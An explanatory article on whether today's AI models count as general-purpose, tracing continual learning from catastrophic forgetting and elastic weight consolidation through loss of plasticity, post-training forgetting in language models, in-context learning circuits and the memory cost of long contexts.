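# Is today's AI general-purpose? The debate over continual learning

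## What "general-purpose" and "continual learning" mean

Continual learning is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping existing abilities. People do this routinely. An accountant in her tenth year does the job better than in her first, and she still has the basic skills she started with. The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are different because their developers finish training them before release and ordinarily leave them unchanged afterward. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and in particular about whether such a model should be called "general-purpose".

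Much, though not all, of the disagreement over whether today's AI is general-purpose arises because "general-purpose" and "learning" each have more than one meaning. By late 2026 AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the same models could write software and translate between dozens of languages. Yet early that year *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, described the lack of continual learning as one of the biggest obstacles to "truly general purpose models". In September 2026 George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found similar confusion about the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI). By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

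### Weights, training and the context window

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large web of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences the other's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces the right outputs.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), this compresses statistical regularities, knowledge of the world and habits of reasoning into the weights. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, for instance using human ratings of the model's answers, so that the model behaves as its developer wants.

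The developer then deploys the model, releasing it to users, and the weights normally stop changing. Millions of people use the same weights, and telling the model that it did well or badly doesn't change them. Transformer sees some sense in this arrangement: if every piece of feedback altered the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode its original training.

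A deployed model can still take in whatever is in its context window, which is the text and other input it can consider at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels. A model can pick up a lot this way. After seeing a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, it can often do further ones correctly, an effect known as in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020. But the window's contents don't carry over to a new session. A product that seems to remember its user saves notes separately and adds them to the window in later sessions. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

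### Two senses of "general-purpose"

European law already defines "general-purpose" for AI models. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the maker puts the model on the market, but it excludes models still used only for research or prototyping. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a German regulator's guidance, gives the contrasting example of a model that only spots faulty components on a production line.

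This is the breadth sense of the word. A model qualifies if it can do many different things competently, however it gained that competence. Article 3 does refer to learning after release in point 1, under which an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the "may" makes adaptiveness optional for all AI systems, and point 63 does not mention it. Today's leading models easily meet the definition in point 63, as did their predecessors some years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further. He told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. In his view, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate.

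The other sense concerns learning, and it is not new either. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, is about machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. The other, which goes back to John McCarthy, is about machines handling tasks that they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, builds on the second. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the test situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent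 by this definition.

Chollet argues that a machine's skill at a task does not show a general ability to learn, because developers can produce any level of skill with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can safely infer that they can learn other things. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its skill may come from its engineers' work. Testing more tasks does not help if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them.

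A system could satisfy the breadth sense and fail the learning sense. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand kinds of office work, with plenty of examples of each, and the model does all of them competently. A firm then asks it to use a bookkeeping program that the firm wrote for itself. A new clerk would learn the program in two weeks. If the model is no better after a month of corrections, or if the developer has to collect thousands of examples and train it again, then it is not general-purpose in the learning sense, however many other kinds of work it can do. A small child is the reverse case, since it can do few things competently but can learn to do nearly all of them.

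Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates, each of which is a frozen version of what the system can do at one task at one moment. For example, a training algorithm for games would be an intelligent system, and the finished network it produces would be a skill program. Chollet's 2019 paper does not apply this distinction to language models, and doing so is probably not straightforward. The distinction suggests that a released model is a skill program and that the intelligence, in Chollet's sense, belongs to the company's whole training operation. But skill programs can also have a working memory and adapt to new situations within their task, and a language model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game from the text in its context window seems to be acquiring a skill. The dispute is roughly about whether the model with its context is a skill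 program or a system that produces skill programs.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, while definitions based on skill acquisition can be so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that they measure aptitude for that puzzle. The second criticism seems to apply more to ARC, the set of puzzles Chollet built to go with his definition, than to the definition itself, which mentions no particular kind of task. Chollet presents the definition only as a useful one, not as the one true definition.

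### What counts as continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a set of professional assignments for testing AI agents, gives a compact definition of continual learning. An agent here is a model together with its harness, the software that manages the model's context, notes, tools and actions. The definition rests on one update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state, meaning whatever the agent keeps outside its weights, such as notes, memories and files that describe a skill. The experience e may include records of the agent's actions, their results, and any feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones. The subscript n counts updates, and a single update can draw on many interactions.

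Suppose an agent sends a booking tool a date in the wrong format and gets an error message. The developer could train the model further on the record of this failure, which changes the weights θ. Or the agent could write "day before month" in a notes file, and the harness could add that line to the context window next time. The weights then stay the same, and the rule reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). A system might also do both, using notes right away and occasionally retraining on what has proved useful. If the agent gets the format right for the rest of the session but saves nothing, it has adapted in context, but no learning carries over to the next task.

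A change in θ or s does not by itself count as learning, since an agent that writes notes but never reads them also satisfies the equation. *Continual Learning Exam* therefore adds the aim that updates should improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) measures the gain from experience by comparing an agent that has its accumulated memory with the same agent after a reset. Both kinds of update can fail to preserve earlier abilities. Training a network on something new can sharply degrade what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Notes do not overwrite the weights, but an old note can rank so low in search results that the agent never sees it again, which in practice amounts to forgetting it.

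Under this definition, an agent with fixed weights and good notes can be a continual learner. Not everyone accepts that. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the host told Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that current assistants keep memories about their users and learn in context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." His co-founder Khurram Javed allowed that context can be part of the state, so long as the weights can change too.

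*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues for this position by comparing an agent's notes to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits from it only if she consults the diary and the situation is similar enough to remind her, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson has it with her everywhere. An agent that only takes notes begins every session with the weights it had at release (θₙ = θ₀), however many notes it has taken. The paper does not deny that the agent and its notes together may improve a great deal, but its test is what the agent retains without the notes.

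*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent, Eko, that explores an environment without outside tasks or rewards and writes down the techniques it finds. If a technique is deleted from the notes, Eko loses that skill. By the test that Xu and colleagues propose, Eko's model has learned nothing. *Is this machine playing?* presents this reliance on notes as an advantage, because people can read and revise what the agent has learned.

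Others also count learning that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that "there's real learning that happens in context". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, though he called in-context learning a little weaker and more short-term than what people do on the job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that continual learning does not strictly require updates to the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the formal reason, which is that an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the memory, so changing the memory changes the behaviour even if the model stays the same.

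The word "learning" is unlikely to settle the debate, and the line between weights and state is less clear than either side needs. Some agents include a small trained component that selects which past case to look up. *Continual Learning Exam* counts that component as state because it lies outside the main model, while Xu and colleagues would group it with the weights because experience has trained it. Researchers can settle whether the two routes, training and keeping notes, perform differently, but Xu and colleagues claim less on this question than their title suggests. Their proof that notes need more examples than training applies only when the fixed model cannot work out a new rule well enough from the examples in its context. They acknowledge that the proof shows no gap when the model can do so.

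### Sample efficiency and generalisation

People who call continual learning the missing piece are often also thinking of how little practice humans need to learn something. Sample efficiency is the amount of practice a system needs to reach a given level, and the update rule puts no limit on it. Suppose a person plays a new card game decently after ten rounds and a machine after fifty thousand. If the machine then learns a second game and still plays the first as well as before, it is a continual learner, even though it needs five thousand times as much practice as the person. A model that picks up the game from five rounds in its context window and loses it when the session closes is sample-efficient but not a continual learner.

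Generalisation is a separate idea, which Chollet describes informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes degrees of it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has never seen generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The classifier's weights are fixed, so it generalises without continual learning. A bookkeeping agent, by contrast, could learn and remember one client's invoice layout after another without getting any better at handling unfamiliar ones. Chollet also notes that a situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. If they built in the relevant knowledge beforehand, a good result may reflect their foresight more than the system's ability to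 generalise.

Continual learning alone would not make a system general-purpose in the learning sense, which also requires roughly human efficiency across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Joscha Bach, who took up the idea of AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire Internet, and should learn much better than we do from far less reading. A model whose weights changed every night would still fail this test of sample efficiency if it needed a library's worth of text for each small improvement.

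## 1989 to 2024: why neural networks forget, and the first remedies

Even a model that could learn every new skill from a few examples would need a way to keep its old ones, and neural networks don't have one by default. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that did addition. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They first trained the network on the 17 sums involving the number one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it only on the 17 corresponding sums involving the number two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

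People forget too, but less completely. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When their learning of the new pairs levelled off, they could still recall more than half of the old ones, as McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly note in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a comparable task, it lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

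Researchers already knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but they had not realised how badly. McCloskey and Cohen called catastrophic forgetting "catastrophic interference". Hetherington and Seidenberg soon found that a network that failed every test on its old material could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace must have survived. According to French, later work also found forgetting that went deeper than this.

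### A model with two weights

French traces the problem to neural networks' use of a single set of weights for everything they learn. Sharing weights makes the networks useful, because what they learn about robins helps them with sparrows, but it also means that any change to the weights for one purpose affects the others.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the weights w = (1, 1) produce. A developer then trains the model on task B alone, where the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0.

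Training follows the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error changes as that weight changes. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, the gradient is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − target) × (x₁, x₂)

For task B this is (w₁, 0). The second weight doesn't change, because its input is zero, and the first shrinks to 0. The model ends at w = (0, 1) and solves B, but its output on A is now 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 2. The gradient contained only B's error, so the updates didn't account for the error they caused on A.

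The model could have learned both tasks. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve A, and any pair with w₁ = 0 solves B, so w = (0, 2) solves both. Training reaches these weights if the developer replays A, which means mixing its example in with B's. As w₁ falls, A's output drops below 2, and A's error pushes both weights up. B's error keeps pushing w₁ back down but has no effect on w₂, so w₂ rises until it reaches 2.

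The general design problem is the stability-plasticity trade-off, between the capacity to keep old knowledge (stability) and the capacity to learn new things (plasticity). If the developer had frozen w₁ at 1 to protect A, the model could never have learned B. With both weights free and only B's data, it learned B and forgot A. Replay avoids the trade-off here only because some pair of weights solves both tasks. Suppose there is also a task C, with input (0, 1) and target 1. C needs w₂ = 1, but A and B together need w₂ = 2, so no values of the two weights can solve all three tasks.

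### Replay, and keeping tasks apart

Replay is one of the oldest remedies, and every version in French's review reduced forgetting. Ordinary training already works in much the same way, since developers shuffle their data so that examples of every kind keep appearing. The drawback is that developers have to store the old data and keep training on it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

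In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a way to reduce forgetting without the old data. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, with the new examples. The pairs can stand in for the old data because they sample the function the network has learned. French reports that this reduced forgetting significantly, though less than replaying the real examples did.

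The two-weight model suggests why. Suppose the random inputs are pairs of numbers that vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and that together they count as much as B's example. The old model's answers to them constrain each weight separately, including w₁ = 1, which has to change for B. Training then settles at w = (0.5, 1), with an error of 0.5 on each task. Replaying the real example from A constrains only the sum of the weights, so the model can move to (0, 2). Pseudopatterns therefore work well to the extent that they resemble the inputs that matter.

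Another way to prevent interference is to stop tasks from sharing weights. A developer could keep w = (1, 1) for task A and train a new pair for task B. Storage grows with every task, though, and the system must identify the current task to pick the right weights. A similar modern method uses low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train without changing the main network.

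The more serious drawback of separate weights is that nothing learned about one item carries over to another. In the early 1990s several researchers tried a milder version, in which a single network used fewer of its units for each item so that different items overlapped less. This reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well to new examples. McClelland and colleagues explain that a network can apply what it has learned about one thing to a related thing only if its representations of the two overlap. For example, a network that stored robins and sparrows in entirely separate places would have to learn that robins have wings and then learn the same about sparrows.

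### Two kinds of memory in the brain

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the mammalian brain solves the problem by having both kinds of store. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns individual events fast and keeps them apart. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping representations that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays recent memories, mixed in with others and possibly during sleep, and each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex.

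Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampal system, a patient known as HM could barely form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within 24 hours of an experience performed at chance, while rats damaged later did much better, as one would expect if memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues had less evidence for the replay itself. Recordings from sleeping rats showed that the hippocampus repeats patterns of recent activity, but in 1995 there was little direct evidence that it passes them on to the neocortex.

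To show why the neocortex should learn slowly, they took a network trained on simple facts about plants and animals and taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. Trained on penguins alone, the network learned the new facts quickly but began to label other animals, and to some extent even plants, as able to swim but not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the rest made learning much slower but did hardly any damage to what the network had already learned.

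The arrangement has its own drawbacks. It needs two memory systems, and moving a memory from one to the other is slow. In some patients amnesia reached back 15 years or more, which suggests that the transfer can take that long. Many details are never transferred. If the trace in the hippocampus fades before the neocortex has absorbed it, memory tends to lose what was peculiar to that event and keep only what it shared with others. Around 1997 French, and separately Ans and Rousset, built artificial systems on the same plan. Each had one network for new material and another for long-term storage, and the two networks exchanged pseudopatterns. Both systems forgot gradually, as people do.

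### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a method that used one network of fixed size and did not need to store data from every old task. They described the lack of continual-learning algorithms as "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". Their method, elastic weight consolidation, slows learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, training minimises

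L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value it had after training on task A. Fᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how sharply A's error would rise if that weight moved. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the springs are stiffer on weights that are important to task A.

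In the two-weight example, A's error is equally sensitive to both weights, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, training minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

Nothing pulls w₂ away from 1, so it stays there. B pulls w₁ towards 0, the spring pulls it towards 1 with equal force, and it stops at 0.5. The result is w = (0.5, 1), with an error of 0.5 on each task, the same as with random pseudopatterns. Changing λ only divides the error differently between the tasks, since w₁ comes to rest at λ/(1 + λ) and the two errors always add up to 1.

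The formula misses the solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. A's error depends on the sum of the two weights, so lowering w₁ doesn't change it if w₂ rises by the same amount. The full curvature matrix captures this because it has an entry for every pair of weights. For task A all four entries are 1, so the penalty becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is A's own error. Training then reaches (0, 2) without any data from A. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the matrix's diagonal, the entries that pair each weight with itself, because the full matrix is too big. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, and language models have billions of weights.

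The diagonal is good enough when tasks depend on different weights. If A's input had been (0, 1), F₁ would have been zero and B could have changed w₁ freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected large networks to leave similar room for change, since many settings of their weights perform equally well and one that suits the new task probably lies close to the old one. Even the full matrix would only be approximate in a deep network, because it describes the error near the old solution and becomes less accurate as the weights move away. It is exact in the example because the model is linear.

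The method worked fairly well in their experiments. The network learned a series of handwriting tasks one after another, each with the image pixels scrambled in a different way, and its errors grew only modestly. They also trained a single network on ten Atari video games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to at most 1 for human level. Without protection, the total never reached 1 out of 10, because the network never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The system also kept a short-term replay buffer and a few separate parameters for each game, so the results don't show the effect of the formula alone.

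Kirkpatrick and colleagues investigated why the score fell short. They added random noise to the weights that they estimated had no effect on a game, and the score fell about as much as it did when they added noise to weights that the method lets change a little. The approximation can therefore protect weights too little as well as too much. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on two sets of handwriting tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on new tasks.

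### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting what it has already learned, a network can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In principle, a network could have either problem completely without having the other at all.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested for this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. (Richard Sutton, of the Sequoia interview, is a co-author.) They paired 1,000 classes at random, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next, stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, seeing each one 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. It was never retested on an earlier pair, so forgetting could not lower its score. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network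 was learning less well.

In the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The version in *Nature* gives up to 88% for the early tasks and no exact figure for the last. Guessing would score 50%, so the network was still learning something. But a linear network, which computes only weighted sums like the two-weight model above, also scores about 77%, so after 2,000 tasks the deep network's extra layers were of little or no use.

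The same thing happened in other settings. One network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, adding five at a time while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its surroundings had not changed.

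Dohare and colleagues found three changes in the networks that accompanied the loss of plasticity. More and more units had gone dead, meaning that they output zero for every input. A dead unit receives no gradient, so it cannot learn. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The weights had also grown larger, which tends to slow training, and the remaining units had become more alike. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and long training gradually reduces that variety.

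Continual backpropagation, their remedy, keeps putting some of the variety back. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing the gradient. The new method adds a running score u for the usefulness of each hidden unit, which it updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum is over its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if it has little influence on the next layer. From time to time the method resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. Since a reset unit starts with a score of zero, it is protected from another reset for a while. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the method resets only about one unit every 200 updates.

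With this change, the network kept its ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and it lost no accuracy relative to retraining in the 100-class experiment. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. That is a little too strong, because in their own experiments L2 regularization, a familiar technique that penalises large weights and adds no randomness, also let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well on scrambled-digit tasks, where the network still lost some plasticity. The experiments also don't show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting, since the ImageNet tasks never tested old knowledge and the 100-class experiment kept training the network on earlier classes.

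It is uncertain how far any of this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of them would have cost too much, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In their experiments, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Short sequences of tasks may cause no loss.

### Forgetting in large language models

As late as 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, an overview of the field, said that deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually. Yet post-training does not wipe out what a language model learned in pretraining. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost. They compared models before and after a stage of further training, in almost 30 combinations that reflect common practice,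 and counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong afterwards. An average score would hide such losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another scores the same as before. They also subtracted the changes expected from guessing. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, for instance, guessing alone should turn about 2% of its answers from right to wrong.

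They found low to moderate forgetting in most cases. It was often worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and frequently accompanied large gains in mathematics. Earlier studies had mostly reported heavier losses, which Harmon and colleagues attributed to differences between the artificial set-ups of continual-learning research and the way developers train models. The results are good news for developers who update a model occasionally, but weaker evidence about a model that would learn from its work every day, because each comparison covers a single stage of training, and the networks of Dohare and colleagues failed only after many tasks.

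Some facts that a language model fails to recall on a test are still stored in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, then trained it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group's facts quickly collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so the ones it recovered must have survived the collapse.

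Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. The internal representations of all the people have something in common, so training on the new facts at first pushes every representation in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model can no longer read them out. To get the new facts right, the model eventually has to tell the new people apart. The common shift interferes with this, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and do not reverse. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. But the recovery depends on the data. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, the model forgot steadily and did not recover the old facts.

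The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching new tasks to a model with 3 billion weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When both versions did equally well on the new task, the one trained with reinforcement learning had kept far more of its old abilities, probably because it learns from answers it was already likely to give and so changes less. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly in a toy image task, but less closely in language models. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods in the reasoning-trained models they examined, but those models also differed in their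 data and starting points, so the comparison was less controlled.

Replay has become easier because a language model can generate its own text to replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model with about a billion weights only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages much like its original training data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. The method is close to the one Robins used in 1995, but his inputs were random and did not resemble the real ones.

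Replay can't increase a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a small model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, which nearly filled its capacity, and then tried to improve its Spanish. Its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse, much as the two-weight model could not take on task C. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

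This helps explain why the findings on model size seem contradictory. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less, but they cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though small models lost more of a few, such as citing sources. In the experiments of Marek and colleagues, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started out equally good at predicting text, presumably because they had more spare capacity, but replay made a much bigger difference than size.

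*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem. In Pythia, a family of open models, forgetting shrank from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a model with 160 million weights to 0.1 in one with 12 billion. But all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the big ones received far fewer tokens per weight. When given more tokens, the big models forgot too, and the paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent". A model that kept learning while in use would keep receiving new data, so a large size might only delay its forgetting.

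## 2020 to 2026: learning from context, notes and retrieval while the weights stay fixed

In-context learning, first demonstrated with GPT-3, leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it cannot overwrite what they already hold. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the model's prompt. The usual method at the time was to fine-tune the weights on thousands of examples of each task.

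On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best at the time for a model that couldn't look anything up. The examples were about other questions, so they can't have taught GPT-3 the answers. Presumably they showed it what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. This matters for the learning sense of "general-purpose", since a model that only recognises tasks cannot go beyond what its training covered.

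### How a model learns from its prompt

Arbitrary labels help to separate the two possibilities. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three models of 3 to 4 billion weights up to a dozen sentences, each followed by a made-up label. In one case, pleasant sentences had the label "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Given a new complaint, the model answered "bar". It could not have learned in training that "bar" means a bad experience, so it must have learned this from the prompt.

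It does so with attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own fixed weights. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each earlier token j:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

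Here d is the length of the lists. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its aⱼ, so the head copies mostly from tokens whose keys match the query.

Gao and Gao traced how this produces the right label. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the kind of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it. The model's internal state at that label then holds both the kind of sentence and the label itself, which later heads use as a key and a value. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its kind with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

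Suppose there are six examples of each kind, the exponent in the formula is 3 for a match and 0 otherwise, and we ignore the other words in the prompt. Each matching label then has a weight of e³, or about 20, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The six matching labels together get 120 out of 126, or 95%, of the head's attention, so for a complaint, 95% of what the head copies is "bar".

To test this account, Gao and Gao moved internal states between pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and in one model the values at the labels in the upper layers accounted for 86% of that effect. Replacing a pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one acted mainly through the keys. The account covers sorting sentences into two groups, but learning an unfamiliar program from its manual presumably involves much more.

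The matching heads are a type of induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predicts that it will continue the same way. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "B" a more likely prediction when "A" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that such heads are major contributors to in-context learning generally. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

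None of this changes the weights. The keys and values store what the model learned from the examples, but only in temporary memory. Once the software discards them, the model loses the meaning it had learned for "bar". If the software sends the same examples with the next prompt, the model recomputes the same keys and values and behaves as if it had remembered.

There is nevertheless a sense in which context acts like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that processing a token with its context gives the same result as processing it without the context but with slightly different weights. For a single layer with weights W, let a be the layer's input without the context and a′ its input with it. The layer's output with the context is Wa′, and it would produce the same output from a if its weights were W + ΔW, where

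ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the missing difference. But ΔW depends on a, so it differs for every token the model processes, and the model never stores it.

### The memory cost of a year's work

The obvious way to make the learning last is to keep everything in the context. A model holds the keys and values of all the tokens in its window, because it compares each new token with them. This store is the KV cache, and the number of bytes it needs per token is

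layers × key-value heads × dimension × 2 × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the dimension of each head as 128 for version 3.1. With 2-byte numbers, that makes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

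The cache for a million tokens then takes about 328 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights. If an agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, it accumulates 25 million tokens in 250 working days. Their cache would take about 8.2 TB, enough to fill a hundred processors with 80 GB of memory each. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's history needs its own cache. At four characters per token, the year's text itself would take only about 100 MB.

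Long contexts also slow the service down. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found that the peak throughput of one processor running a small Llama model fell 77-fold when contexts grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

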